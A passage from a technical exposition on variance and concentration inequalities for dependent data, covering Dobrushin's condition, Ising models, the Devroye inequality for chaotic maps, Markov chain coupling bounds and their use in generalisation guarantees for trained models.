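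(2 + 2ρ) / (2(1 − ρ²)) = 1/(1 − ρ),

and C cannot be smaller than this.

To see that this value suffices, write f as a constant plus multiples of X_1 + X_2, X_1 − X_2 and X_1X_2. Every function of two signs has this form, and the three parts are uncorrelated. Now apply the operation that sends f to (f − E_1[f]) + (f − E_2[f]). It multiplies X_1 + X_2 by 1 − ρ, because E_1 turns X_1 into ρX_2 and E_2 turns X_2 into ρX_1. In the same way it multiplies X_1 − X_2 by 1 + ρ, and X_1X_2 − ρ by 2. If the three parts of f have variances V_+, V_− and V_×, it follows that

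E[Var_1(f)] + E[Var_2(f)] = (1 − ρ)V_+ + (1 + ρ)V_− + 2V_×.

The smallest of the three coefficients is 1 − ρ, so the right side is at least (1 − ρ) Var(f), which gives C = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the coefficients are 1, 1 and 2, the weights in Hoeffding's decomposition for independent variables. For negative ρ, the difference X_1 − X_2 becomes the worst function, and C = 1/(1 − |ρ|).

Two successive states of the two-state machine have correlation 0.9, so C = 10 for them. As ρ approaches 1, the two variables become copies of each other and C grows without limit.

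### Dobrushin's condition

For larger samples an exact solution is rarely possible, and one wants a condition that can be checked example by example. The influence I_{j→i} of example j on example i is the largest total variation distance between two conditional distributions of Z_i given all the other examples, where the two settings of the others differ only in example j. These numbers form an n × n matrix with zeros on the diagonal. The Dobrushin coefficient α is the largest row sum,

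α = max over i of Σ I_{j→i},

which is the greatest total influence that any one example receives. Dobrushin's condition, from his work of 1968 on models in statistical physics, is α < 1.

For finitely many possible values, all combinations of which can occur, the condition gives C ≤ 1/(1 − α) by a short argument about sensitivity constants. Let c_j be the sensitivity constants of f, and average f over a redraw of example i. The averaged function no longer depends on example i, so its own constant there is zero. Changing another example j now has two effects. It changes f directly, by at most c_j, and it shifts the distribution of the redrawn example i, which changes the average by at most I_{j→i}c_i. The total of the sensitivity constants therefore loses c_i and gains at most αc_i. Averaging over the random choice of i shows that one step of Glauber dynamics multiplies the total by at most

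1 − (1 − α)/n.

This applies to an eigenfunction f with Pf = λ_2 f. One step multiplies f, and hence its sensitivity constants, by λ_2. So λ_2 is at most 1 − (1 − α)/n, the spectral gap is at least (1 − α)/n, and C ≤ 1/(1 − α). For the two signs above, α = ρ and the bound is exact.

The two-state machine narrowly satisfies the condition. A state in the middle of a run depends on the rest only through its two neighbours. If both neighbours are A, the state is A with probability 0.95²/(0.95² + 0.05²), about 0.997. If they differ, it is A with probability 1/2. So each neighbour has influence 0.497, which gives α = 0.9945 and C ≤ 181.

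For long runs, no smaller constant works. By the formula for correlated losses, the number of A's among n states has variance of about 4.75n. The expected conditional variance of one state, coded as 0 or 1, is 0.0262, because its neighbours usually make its value nearly certain. The ratio of 4.75 to 0.0262 is again 181.

But the convenient bound n/C on the effective sample size is loose here. For 100,000 steps it guarantees 552 independent examples, when the constant model has about 5,260. The bound is loose because it replaces the conditional variance with the much larger full variance σ², and it gets looser the longer the machine stays in one state. If the machine switched with probability 0.005, the variance of the empirical risk would be 199 times its value for independent examples, and C would be 19,801. Roughly, C grows with the square of the time the machine spends in one state, while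 the true variance grows only in proportion to that time.

### High-temperature models

The Ising model, originally a model of a magnet, places a sign x_i = ±1 on each vertex of a graph and gives every configuration a probability proportional to

exp(β Σ x_i x_j),

where the sum runs over the edges. For positive β neighbours tend to agree. Physicists call β the inverse temperature, so weak dependence means high temperature. Changing one neighbour of a vertex changes the probability that its sign is +1 by at most tanh β. On a graph in which no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, Dobrushin's condition therefore holds whenever Δ tanh β < 1.

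In the Curie–Weiss model every vertex is a neighbour of every other, and the interaction of each pair is β/n instead of β. No two signs are independent, however large n is. Each influence is at most β/n, so α < β, and C ≤ 1/(1 − β) for every β < 1. This bound on C is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9. The bound n/C on the effective sample size is nearly exact for large n, because the variance of the mean sign is close to 1/((1 − β)n). Unlike the states of the machine, each sign remains almost undetermined even when all the others are known, so using the full variance loses little.

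C stops being bounded at β = 1. The sum of the signs then has a standard deviation of order n^(3/4) instead of √n, so C must be at least of order √n. *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises results that Glauber dynamics mixes in a time of order n^(3/2) at β = 1, which implies that C is also at most of order √n.

For β > 1, C is exponential in n. Let f be 1 if most signs are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 1/4 when n is odd. Redrawing one sign can then change f only if the numbers of +1s and −1s differ by one, which is exponentially unlikely because one sign almost always outnumbers the other by a fixed proportion of n. The failure of the inequality here reflects an actual lack of concentration, since the mean sign lies near m or −m, and more data from the same configuration does not bring it to its expectation of zero.

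The pattern is similar on the square lattice. *Critical Ising on the square lattice mixes in polynomial time* (2010) proves that the inverse gap grows at most polynomially in the side length at the critical temperature. Above that temperature, the inverse gap stays bounded. At low temperature, a different kind of variance inequality is needed.

Dobrushin's condition sums the absolute values of the influences, which can make it much stricter than necessary. Guo, Spielman and Zhang (2026), in *Subgaussian Vector Balancing by an Ising Model*, study Ising models in which each pair has its own interaction J_ij, positive or negative. Let T be the matrix with entries tanh J_ij. If its largest eigenvalue λ is below 1, then the spectral gap is at least (1 − λ)/n, and so C ≤ 1/(1 − λ).

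They apply this to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where the interactions are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance β²/n. The largest eigenvalue is close to 2β, so for β = 0.1 and a large sample, C is at most about 1.25. With n = 10,000, the absolute interactions of one vertex add up to about 8, so Dobrushin's condition fails by a wide margin even though C is close to its value for independent variables.

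Caputo and colleagues prove a stronger inequality that uses entropies instead of variances. The entropy of a positive function f is E[f ln f] − E[f] ln E[f]. Setting f = 1 + εg and letting ε go to zero turns the entropy version into the variance version for g, with the same C. Their sufficient condition resembles Dobrushin's but compares ratios of conditional probabilities. It covers the Curie–Weiss model only up to about β = 0.1, and they say that such numbers are far from optimal.

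Spectral independence, which Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan introduced in 2020, narrows the remaining gap. For binary variables, C is at least the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Spectral independence requires a fixed bound on this eigenvalue for the distribution and for every conditional distribution obtained by fixing some of the variables. In their monograph, Chen and colleagues explain how, on graphs of bounded degree, these bounds on pairwise correlations imply a bounded C.

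For the Ising model, spectral independence covers every β with (Δ − 1) tanh β < 1. Below this threshold, the sign at the root of an infinite tree does not depend on signs infinitely far away. When Δ = 3, spectral independence covers β up to 0.55, while the simple version of Dobrushin's condition covers β only up to 0.35. When Δ = 2, as in a chain, every finite β satisfies the condition, which is consistent with the two-state machine having finite C for any positive switching probability.

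### Learning from network data under Dobrushin's condition

Data from a social network have no natural order, so there is no time lag over which their dependence could decay. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2019) derives learning guarantees for this setting. One of its motivating examples is a model of voters in which Glauber dynamics describes how people change their preferences. Each person starts with a party preference, and at every step a random person revises theirs at random, with odds that depend on their friends' current preferences. After a long time, the preferences follow an Ising-type distribution.

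They assume that all m training examples have the same distribution D and that their joint distribution satisfies Dobrushin's condition. The risk is the expected loss on a new example from D, which corresponds to the stationary risk of a time series. It differs from the risk for a friend of someone in the sample, because the observed labels would help to predict the friend's label.

Their starting point is an exponential inequality that they take from Külske and Chatterjee. For a function with sensitivity constants c_i,

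P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(1 − α)t² / (2 Σ c_i²)).

At α = 0, the exponential inequality is McDiarmid's inequality with an exponent four times smaller. The variance bound, which uses Chebyshev's inequality with variance C/(4n), is competitive with it only at modest confidence levels. For the two-state machine's empirical risk over 100,000 steps, the exponential inequality gives a margin of 0.116 at 95% confidence, and the variance bound gives 0.095. At 99.9% confidence, the margins are 0.17 and 0.67 respectively.

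Learnability is the first of their two main results. It concerns the zero-one loss and learners that work by sample compression. Such a learner selects k of the m examples and builds from them alone a model that fits the whole sample at least as well as any model in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of this model is within ε of the best risk in the class once m reaches

(C(α) k log(k/ε²) + log(1/δ)) / ((1 − α)ε²),

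where C(α) depends only on the Dobrushin coefficient. A class of VC dimension d has compression schemes of size of order d log m. Relative to independent data, the price is therefore a factor that depends on α and some logarithmic factors in the sample size.

The proof avoids the ghost sample. It first fixes which k examples the learner selects, so that their values determine the model. Conditioning on these values leaves a distribution that still satisfies Dobrushin's condition with the same α, so the model's average loss on the other examples concentrates around its conditional expectation. That expectation could differ from the risk, because the other examples depend on the selected ones. To bound the difference, Dagan and colleagues run two copies of Glauber dynamics, one for each of two settings of the k examples, and match their random choices as closely as possible. On average, the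 two copies end up differing in at most kα/(1 − α) of the remaining examples. For losses in [0, 1], the conditional expectation therefore differs from the risk by at most (2 − α)k/((1 − α)m), which is negligible when k is small compared with m. The last step is a union bound over the possible selections, of which there are at most m^k.

The second result is uniform convergence. Dagan and colleagues could not derive it from Dobrushin's condition, α < 1, and did not know whether it holds under that condition for all classes of finite VC dimension. They use a stricter measure of dependence, the log-influence. To define it, they fix all examples except i and j, let each of these two take either of two values, and form the odds ratio of the four resulting probabilities. The log-influence is a quarter of the largest logarithm this ratio can have. In the Ising model it equals β for neighbours. The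 log-coefficient α_log is the largest total of log-influences on any one example, and is never smaller than α.

If α_log < 1/2, the expected value of the largest gap is at most a constant times

G / √(1 − 2α_log),

where G is the Gaussian complexity of the class, the expected maximum over its models of the average loss after each loss has been multiplied by an independent standard normal variable. For a class of VC dimension d this gives a gap of order √(d/m), as for independent data, with a larger constant.

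The threshold 1/2 comes from the ghost sample. In the classical proof, independent coin tosses decide for each i whether to swap the real and ghost examples. When the data are dependent, the tosses become dependent given the pooled examples. For instance, if the pool contains strings of agreeing neighbours, some patterns of swaps are more likely than others. The log-influences of the tosses can be up to twice those of the data, so Dobrushin's condition holds for the tosses if α_log < 1/2. Dagan and colleagues suspect that the theorem remains true for α_log up to 1.

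This restriction excludes the two-state machine by a wide margin. Each neighbour has log-influence 1.47, so α_log is 2.94. The machine would meet the condition only if it switched with probability above 0.38 at every step. The learnability theorem applies to it, but the sample size includes a factor of 1/(1 − α) = 181. Other work on networks replaces Dobrushin's condition. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) extends a mixing condition to graphs, and *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) uses dependency graphs.

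### When the other examples determine each one

Approximate tensorisation fails for data from an invertible deterministic system. Let X_1 be a uniformly random point on a circle of circumference 1, and let each later point lie a fixed distance θ further round, where θ is irrational. Any single point determines all the others, so every conditional variance is zero and Glauber dynamics never moves. The right side of the inequality is then zero for every f, so no finite C exists.

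Yet the time averages of this system converge, and faster than for independent data. For the function cos(2πx), adding up the n terms as a geometric series shows that the variance of the average is

sin²(πnθ) / (2n² sin²(πθ)),

which falls at least as fast as 1/n². If θ is the fractional part of √2, the average over 100 points has a standard deviation of at most 0.0073, against 0.071 for 100 independent points. The absence of a finite C therefore does not imply that an empirical risk is unreliable. It means that single redraws carry no information about the variance.

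Random permutations have the same defect without any dynamics. As *Concentration inequalities for bounded functionals via generalized log-Sobolev inequalities* (2018) points out, the other entries of a permutation always determine the remaining one. The inequality has to hold for every function, and restricting the functions can restore it. Suppose an analyst draws r records without replacement from a list of N and considers only functions that ignore the order of the draws, such as the empirical risk. Redrawing one record then means choosing uniformly among those not currently in use. Anari, Liu, Oveis Gharan and Vinzant proved that a more general process on sets has a relaxation time of at most r steps, a theorem presented in the monograph by Chen and colleagues. The inequality therefore holds for these functions with C = 1.

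In a deterministic system that is not invertible, some randomness remains once the other points are known, but not enough for the Efron–Stein inequality to hold. The doubling map, for example, sends a number x between 0 and 1 to the fractional part of 2x. If X_1 is uniformly random, the later points narrow it to two candidates that lie 1/2 apart, while every later point is fixed by the one before it. For the average of n points, the sum of the expected conditional variances is therefore 1/(16n²), all of it from the first point. The true variance is about 1/(4n), because the correlation between points k steps apart is 2^(−k) and the effective sample size is about n/3. The true variance is thus larger than the sum by a factor of about 4n, and for a function of the last point alone the sum is zero. Chaotic maps of this kind can still satisfy the Devroye inequality, which measures how much f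 could change when each point changes, even if the other points rule out that change.

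## Variance inequalities for one trajectory or one random field

In the doubling map, each point determines all later ones, so redrawing one point given the others can change only the first point, and the Efron–Stein sum is far too small to bound the variance. The Devroye inequality avoids this problem by using worst-case sensitivity instead. It holds for many chaotic systems, and a version holds for the Ising model at low temperature.

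### Worst-case sensitivity instead of conditional variance

Let the observations take values in a space with a distance. A function K of n observations is coordinate-wise Lipschitz with constants L_1, …, L_n if moving observation i by a distance r, with the others fixed, changes K by at most L_i r. In the definition of Chazottes, Collet and Schmitt, in *Statistical Consequences of Devroye Inequality for Processes*, a stationary process satisfies the Devroye inequality if there is a constant D such that

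Var(K(X_1, …, X_n)) ≤ D Σ L_i²

for every n and every such K. The same D has to work for all sample sizes. The name refers to Luc Devroye, who proved the inequality for independent variables with finitely many possible values.

If no two points are more than 1 apart, the sensitivity constants satisfy c_i ≤ L_i. The Efron–Stein inequality then gives D = 1/4 for independent observations, and approximate tensorisation gives D = C/4 if C stays bounded as n grows. The converse fails because conditional variances depend on which moves the distribution allows, while L_i depends only on K. For the average of n points of the doubling map, every L_i is 1/n, so the right side is D/n, which is the correct order. The Efron–Stein sum is only of order 1/n².

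Not every deterministic system qualifies. Take the points that move round a circle by a fixed irrational step θ, and let K turn each point back to where the trajectory began before adding up cosines:

K = Σ cos(2π(x_i − (i − 1)θ)).

All n terms equal cos(2πX_1), so the variance is n²/2. Each L_i is 2π, so Σ L_i² is 4π²n and D would have to be at least n/79. The plain time averages of this system converge very fast, but the Devroye inequality covers all coordinate-wise Lipschitz functions, including those like this one whose variance is large because the dependence never fades.

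The restriction to Lipschitz functions is also necessary. In binary, the doubling map deletes the first digit of a number, so the first digit of X_n is also digit n − i + 1 of X_i. The sum of these digits over i is n times a fair coin toss and has variance n²/4. Changing one observation changes the sum by at most 1, so a version of the inequality with c_i in place of L_i would require D ≥ n/4. The sum has no finite Lipschitz constants L_i, because an arbitrarily small change in X_i can change a digit.

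This rules out the zero-one loss on continuous data, because that loss jumps at the boundary between two predictions. Chazottes and colleagues have the same problem with a statistic that counts pairs of points closer than ε. They replace the jump with a ramp of slope proportional to 1/ε, which gives a variance bound of a constant divided by ε²n. If the loss of every model in a class changes by at most L per unit of distance, the largest generalisation gap has variance at most DL²/n, whatever the size of the class. When the observations take finitely many values and any two different values are 1 apart, L_i equals c_i and every bounded loss is allowed.

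### Revealing a trajectory backwards

The doubling map shows how a proof works, and here it even gives the exact constant. In the proof of the Efron–Stein inequality, one reveals the examples in time order, but with the doubling map X_1 determines all later points, so revealing it removes all the randomness at once. Revealing the points from last to first spreads the randomness out, because given X_{i+1}, X_i is one of two candidates 1/2 apart, each with probability 1/2. In reverse order, the system is a Markov chain that moves to a random predecessor at each step.

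Let M_i be the expected value of K given X_i and all later points, and let V_i = M_i − M_{i+1}. These differences are again uncorrelated, so

Var(K) = Σ E[V_i²].

The sum runs over all i ≥ 1. It includes times after n, because later points also carry information about the sample.

V_i is, up to its sign, half the difference between the expected values of K under the two candidates for X_i. To bound this difference, construct a history for each candidate and let the same coin tosses choose the predecessors in both. Such a joint construction of two random objects is a coupling. The histories are 1/2 apart at time i, and each step back halves the distance, so

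|V_i| ≤ ½ Σ 2^(−k−1) L_{i−k},

where the sum runs over k = 0, …, i − 1 and L_j is zero for j > n. The weights 2^(−k−2) add up to at most 1/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

V_i² ≤ ½ Σ 2^(−k−2) L_{i−k}².

Summing over i gives each L_j² a total weight of 1/4, so D = 1/4. No smaller constant works, because the variance of the average approaches 1/(4n) for large n. The best constant for independent uniform numbers is 1/12, which is a third as large and so agrees with the effective sample size of n/3.

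Chazottes and Gouëzel (2011), in *Optimal concentration inequalities for dynamical systems*, present this scheme for symbolic sequences in which some transitions are forbidden. They bound |V_i| by a constant times Σ ρ^k L_{i−k} for some ρ < 1, using decay of correlations instead of shared coin tosses. The transfer operator averages a function over all predecessors of a point, weighted by their probabilities. If it has a spectral gap, applying it k times to a Lipschitz function gives nearly the same value at every point, with an error of order ρ^k. The two candidates for X_i therefore have almost the same distant past on average, and only the L_j with j shortly before i contribute much to V_i.

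### Coupling matrices and Markov chains

For a process with fresh randomness at every step, one can reveal the observations forwards. Chazottes, Collet and colleagues, in *Concentration inequalities for random fields via coupling*, fix the observations before time i and compare two values, a and b, for observation i. They couple the two resulting futures so that they agree as much as possible. Entry (i, j) of the coupling matrix is the probability that the futures still differ at time j, for the worst choice of a and b. The diagonal entries are 1, and for independent observations all the others are zero. Since a difference at time j changes the function by at most c_j, the martingale difference at time i satisfies

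|V_i| ≤ Σ D_ij c_j,

where the sum runs over j ≥ i.

The entries D_ij depend on the observations before time i. Suppose that replacing each entry by its largest value over all pasts gives a matrix of finite norm Δ, where the norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Then

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/(Δ² Σ c_i²)).

If some pasts make this norm infinite, one can replace each matrix entry with its root-mean-square over pasts. The variance is then at most the squared norm of the new matrix times Σ c_i², which can be finite even when the exponential bound fails.

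In the two-state machine, one future starts in A and the other in B. The best coupling brings them together with probability 0.1 at each step, and they then stay together, so D_ij = 0.9^(j−i). The powers of 0.9 sum to 10, so the norm is at most 10. Given the past, each V_i has a range of at most Σ D_ij c_j, so its variance is at most a quarter of the square of that sum. This gives D = 10²/4 = 25, which improves on the 181/4 ≈ 45 from approximate tensorisation. The mean loss of the constant model gives a lower bound of only 4.75 on D.

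The excess grows with the length of the runs, because the coupling bound squares the time that the two futures need to meet. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, removes the square by cutting the chain into blocks. Let τ(ε) be the number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states are within total variation distance ε, and let each block contain at most τ(ε) successive states. Two futures may still disagree throughout the next block, but in the blocks after that they disagree with probability at most ε, ε² and so on. The norm of the matrix for the blocks is thus at most (2 − ε)/(1 − ε), and the block length enters the final bound only once:

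P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/(τ_min Σ c_i²)),

where τ_min is the smallest value of τ(ε)((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))² over all ε. For a chain whose transition probabilities do not change over time, τ_min is at most nine times the mixing time at ε = 1/4. For the two-state machine, the best choice is blocks of six states, which gives τ_min = 59 and D = 59/4.

| How D is obtained | Switching probability 0.05 | Switching probability 0.005 |
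|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, from the constant model's mean loss | 4.75 | 49.75 |
| Paulin's blocks | 14.7 | 154 |
| Coupling matrix without blocks | 25 | 2,500 |
| Approximate tensorisation (C/4) | 45 | 4,950 |

When the runs become ten times as long, the lower limit and Paulin's constant grow about tenfold, and the other two grow about a hundredfold. For 100,000 steps at the original switching probability, Paulin's inequality puts the constant model's empirical risk within 0.033 of its risk with 95% confidence and within 0.047 with 99.9% confidence, compared with 0.116 and 0.17 from Dobrushin's condition. Paulin's margins also bound how far the largest generalisation gap is from its mean, because the gap's sensitivity constants are also at most 1/n.

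The same constants hold for a hidden Markov chain, in which each observation depends only on the current state of an unobserved chain. An analyst who observes the two-state machine through a noisy sensor can therefore use the machine's own mixing time, if the sensor's errors are independent given the states.

Paulin builds these bounds on Marton couplings. For each revealed history and each pair of values for the next variable, a Marton coupling is any joint construction of the two continuations that gives each its correct distribution. The freedom to choose the construction matters when the variables have no natural order in time. One example is a random permutation of N items, for which approximate tensorisation fails. After i − 1 entries are known, suppose entry i could be a or b. If it is a, item b appears at a random later position. Putting a at that position instead gives a valid continuation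 for b, and the two continuations differ only there. Each later entry in row i of the matrix is then 1/(N − i). By Hardy's inequality for averages, the matrix's norm is at most 3, so the variance of any function of the permutation is at most (9/4) Σ c_i² for every N.

For sums of a fixed function of the state, Paulin obtains sharper bounds from eigenvalues. If a stationary chain is reversible with spectral gap γ, and f has variance σ² in a single state, then

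Var(f(X_1) + … + f(X_n)) ≤ 2nσ²/γ.

The two-state machine has γ = 0.1, so the bound is 20nσ², and the exact value for long runs is 19nσ². This method does not cover the largest generalisation gap, because that gap is not a sum. For a non-reversible chain, Paulin runs the chain k steps forwards and then k steps in reversed time, which gives a reversible chain. The pseudo spectral gap γ_ps is the largest value, over all k, of this new chain's spectral gap divided by k. The variance of the sum is at most 4nσ²/γ_ps. Since γ_ps is at least 1/(2t_mix), where t_mix is again the mixing time at ε = 1/4, the variance is at most 8t_mix times its value for independent observations.

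If the function changes with time, the variance bound needs a stronger condition, even for a reversible chain. Paulin's example is a two-state chain that switches state at every step. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so γ = 2, and a sum that counts +1 for one state and −1 for the other stays between −1 and 1. Reversing the sign of the function at every second step makes all terms equal, and the variance of the sum becomes n². The bound must therefore use the absolute spectral gap, the distance from 1 to the largest absolute value of the other eigenvalues, which is zero for this chain.

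Paulin's inequality for general functions requires a finite mixing time, so the chain must converge to its stationary distribution at a rate that does not depend on where it started. Chains with infinitely many states often violate this. For example, a queue with a million customers takes far longer to return to normal than one with ten. Dedecker and Gouëzel (2014), in *Subgaussian concentration inequalities for geometrically ergodic Markov chains*, allow the rate to depend on the starting state, provided that the distance to the stationary distribution still falls exponentially from almost every state. They also require the chain to be aperiodic, which excludes the strictly alternating chain. They note that polynomial inequalities are still available if the times between returns to a suitable set have only polynomial tails.

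### Chaotic systems with exponentially rare long returns

The doubling map stretches distances everywhere. Many chaotic systems stretch only in some directions or at some times, so a single step of the proof may not shrink the distance between two histories. Lai-Sang Young's construction from the 1990s handles such systems by using the times when a trajectory returns to a well-behaved reference set. The system may stretch distances little between returns, but it stretches them by at least a fixed amount by each return. The probability of a long wait between returns then determines how fast dependence on the past decays.

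*Devroye Inequality for a Class of Non-Uniformly Hyperbolic Dynamical Systems* (Chazottes, Collet and Schmitt, 2005) proves the Devroye inequality for systems in which the probability of waiting more than n steps falls exponentially in n. These systems include a particle that bounces between convex obstacles and, for a set of parameters of positive measure, the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional model of chaos. The theorem also covers Hölder functions, for which a move by a distance r changes K by at most a constant times r^η, with 0 < η ≤ 1. D then depends on η.

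Many of these systems are invertible, so each point has only one predecessor and there is nothing to average over when time runs backwards. Chazottes and colleagues therefore merge all points whose futures converge. The merged system is not invertible, and its transfer operator has a spectral gap. To move K to the merged system, they approximate it by a function that is constant on small pieces, with finer pieces for later observations. The total error is at most a constant times Σ L_k/k. Because Σ 1/k² is finite, its square is at most a constant times Σ L_k², the form the Devroye inequality requires.

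They left two problems open: whether an exponential inequality holds for the same systems, and what happens when long waits are only polynomially rare. Chazottes and Gouëzel settled the former by proving, for systems with exponentially rare long waits,

P(|K − E[K]| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(4B Σ L_i²)),

with a constant B that depends on the system but not on n or K. However, the proof does not aim for a good value of B, and the 2005 theorem likewise only asserts that some D exists. Both results give the rate at which deviations shrink. To compute a numerical margin for a given data set, an analyst would need a separate estimate of the constant, whereas Paulin's bounds require only a mixing time or a spectral gap.

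### The map with an indifferent fixed point

Polynomially rare long waits arise in a small modification of the doubling map. For 0 < α < 1, let

T(x) = x + 2^α x^(1+α) for x below 1/2,

and let T(x) = 2x − 1 for the other x. At α = 0 this is the doubling map. For positive α the slope at the fixed point 0 is exactly 1, so the fixed point is "indifferent": points very close to it barely move away. With α = 0.4, a trajectory that starts at 0.0001 needs roughly 80 steps to leave the left half of the interval. Under the doubling map it needs 13. Trajectories therefore alternate between chaotic stretches and long quiet spells near 0, and correlations at lag k decay only as k^(−(1/α − 1)).

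Chazottes, Collet and colleagues (2008), in *A concentration inequality for interval maps with an indifferent fixed point*, prove the Devroye inequality for this map when α is below 4 − √15, about 0.127. The transfer operator has no spectral gap here, so they work directly with the decay of correlations. They reveal the trajectory backwards and replace its past, one point at a time, with an independent copy. For each replacement, they need two histories that end at different points but stay close on average. They use the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem to show that such a coupling exists, without constructing it explicitly. The theorem guarantees a good coupling if the expected values of all suitable Lipschitz functions are nearly equal under the two histories.

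The limit on α arises because two steps in these estimates weaken the known correlation bound, which holds for smooth functions. Converting it into a bound on an average absolute error raises it to the power (1 − α)/3, and converting that into a bound at every point requires taking a square root. The errors at lag k are then of order k to the power −(1/α − 1)(1 − α)/6, and their sum over k is finite only if (1 − α)² > 6α, which means α < 4 − √15.

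Chazottes and Gouëzel later showed that this limit belonged to the proof and not to the map. By counting returns to the reference set, they prove for every α < 1/2 that

P(|K − E[K]| > t) ≤ B (Σ L_i²)^(1/α − 1) / t^(2/α − 2),

where B again does not depend on n or K. This implies the Devroye inequality over the whole range and, for smaller α, much more. For the average of a Lipschitz function at α = 0.1, the probability of a deviation of fixed size falls at least as fast as n^(−9), compared with the 1/n that Chebyshev's inequality gives. At α = 0.4 it falls as n^(−1.5).

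No Gaussian-type bound, in which the probability falls exponentially in n, can hold for this map. A trajectory that starts within a small multiple of n^(−1/α) of the fixed point at 0 stays near it for all n steps. The stationary density grows like x^(−α) near 0, so such a start has probability of order n^(−(1/α − 1)), which exceeds exp(−cn) for any c > 0 when n is large. The whole sample then lies near 0, and a model's average loss is close to its loss at 0 instead of its risk. The upper bound of Chazottes and Gouëzel has the same power of n, so that power cannot be improved.

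The Devroye inequality itself fails at α = 1/2. Correlations decay as 1/k, so their sum up to lag n grows like ln n, and the variance of an average is of order (ln n)/n for functions whose value at 0 differs from their mean. For larger α the variance falls even more slowly, as n^(−(1/α − 1)). At α = 3/4, a million observations have an effective sample size of order 100. *Moment bounds and concentration inequalities for slowly mixing dynamical systems* (Gouëzel and Melbourne, 2014) gives optimal inequalities for systems of this kind, including those whose sums must be scaled by √(n ln n) instead of √n.

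### The Ising model at low temperature

In the Ising model, low temperature plays a role similar to that of the quiet spells near the fixed point. The earlier results on approximate tensorisation covered weak interactions, while Chazottes and colleagues study strong ones, on a grid of dimension d ≥ 2, in the "plus phase". To obtain this phase, one fixes all signs outside a large box at +1 and lets the box grow. A typical configuration then has mostly +1 signs, with scattered islands of −1.

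The magnetisation is the mean of the n = ℓ^d signs in a box of side length ℓ. It can fall well below its expected value if one large island of −1 forms. The interaction penalises only neighbours that disagree, and these lie along the island's boundary, so the probability of such an island is about exp(−cℓ^(d−1)). An exponential concentration inequality would require this probability to be at most exp(−c′ℓ^d). On a square of side 1,000, the first exponent is of order one thousand and the second is of order one million. Exponential concentration therefore cannot hold with a constant independent of n.

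Bounds on all moments survive. For sufficiently large β, and for any function f of finitely many signs,

E[(f − E[f])^(2p)] ≤ C_p (Σ c_i²)^p

for every whole number p ≥ 1. The case p = 1 is the Devroye inequality. Changing one sign changes the magnetisation by 2/n, so its variance is at most 4C_1/n. Higher values of p show that the probability of a fixed deviation falls faster than any power of n. There is also a "stretched-exponential" bound, in which this probability is at most 4 exp(−c n^(ρ/2)) for some ρ < 1. In two dimensions the large islands have probability of order exp(−c√n), so the two are compatible.

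The proof reveals the signs along a spiral that starts at one site, and couples two continuations that differ at a single site x. A disagreement can reach a distant site y only along a path of disagreeing sites, because a closed ring of agreement around x prevents disagreement outside it. If the signs already revealed contain enough +1s, long paths of disagreement are exponentially unlikely. Otherwise, the coupling gives a useful bound only at distances from x greater than some length that depends on the revealed signs. This length has no upper limit, so the coupling matrix has no useful bound that holds for all configurations. But large values of the length are rare enough that all its moments are finite, which is enough to bound the averaged matrix.

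The restriction to one phase is necessary. Reversing every sign turns the plus phase, with mean sign m, into a minus phase with mean sign −m. If a fair coin toss decides which phase the data come from, the magnetisation has variance close to m² in a box of any size, while Σ c_i² is 4/n, so no constant D works for every n. The moment bounds therefore concern the risk within the plus phase, and a model evaluated on data from that phase may have a different risk in the minus phase.

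## From a variance bound to a guarantee for a trained model

A variance inequality limits how far a function of the sample strays from its expected value. A guarantee for a trained model also requires choosing the function and showing that its expected value is small. Uniform convergence uses the largest generalisation gap over a class of models, while algorithmic stability uses the gap of the one model that the algorithm returns. In both cases the variance step needs little change for dependent data, and most of the difficulty is in bounding the expected value. From here on, R(h) is the stationary risk.

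### The largest gap over a class

Suppose that M models have losses between 0 and 1, and that approximate tensorisation holds with constant C. Each model's empirical risk then has variance at most C/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality and a union bound, the probability that at least one model's empirical risk differs from its expected risk by ε or more is at most MC/(4nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(MC/(4nδ)). This margin is about 32 times larger for 1,000 models than for a single model, and it is infinite for an infinite class.

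It is better to apply Chebyshev's inequality only once, to the largest gap

G = max (R(h) − R_n(h)),

where the maximum runs over all models h in the class. By the earlier result, G also has variance at most C/(4n), whatever the size of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

G ≤ E[G] + √(C/(4nδ)).

No model in the class has a larger gap than G, not even one that the learner picked after looking at the sample. The trained model ĥ therefore satisfies

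R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(ĥ) + E[G] + √(C/(4nδ)).

If the Devroye inequality holds and the losses change by at most L per unit of distance, the variance of G is at most DL²/n and the last term becomes L√(D/(nδ)).

For the two-state machine with 100,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.095 with C = 181 and 0.054 with Paulin's D = 59/4. Both figures apply when each loss depends on only one state. If a forecaster reads the last w states, each state enters up to w + 1 losses, and the last term is up to w + 1 times as large.

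The argument holds only when R(h) is a fixed number, so it does not cover the next-step risk. For the constant model on the two-state machine, the next-step risk minus the empirical risk has a standard deviation near 0.45 however long the sample is.

The bound still depends on M. If only variances are available, the natural way to bound E[G] is to use the fact that G² is at most the sum of the squared gaps, which gives E[G] ≤ √(MC/(4n)). However, √M and 1/√δ are now added instead of multiplied, so for 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the total margin is 42 times √(C/(4n)), compared with 316 times for the union bound. A bound that grows with the logarithm of M, or that covers infinite classes, needs another way to control E[G].

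### Why the expected gap is harder

The classical tool is symmetrisation, which bounds E[G] by the Rademacher complexity of the class. This is the expected value of

max (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ(h, Z_i),

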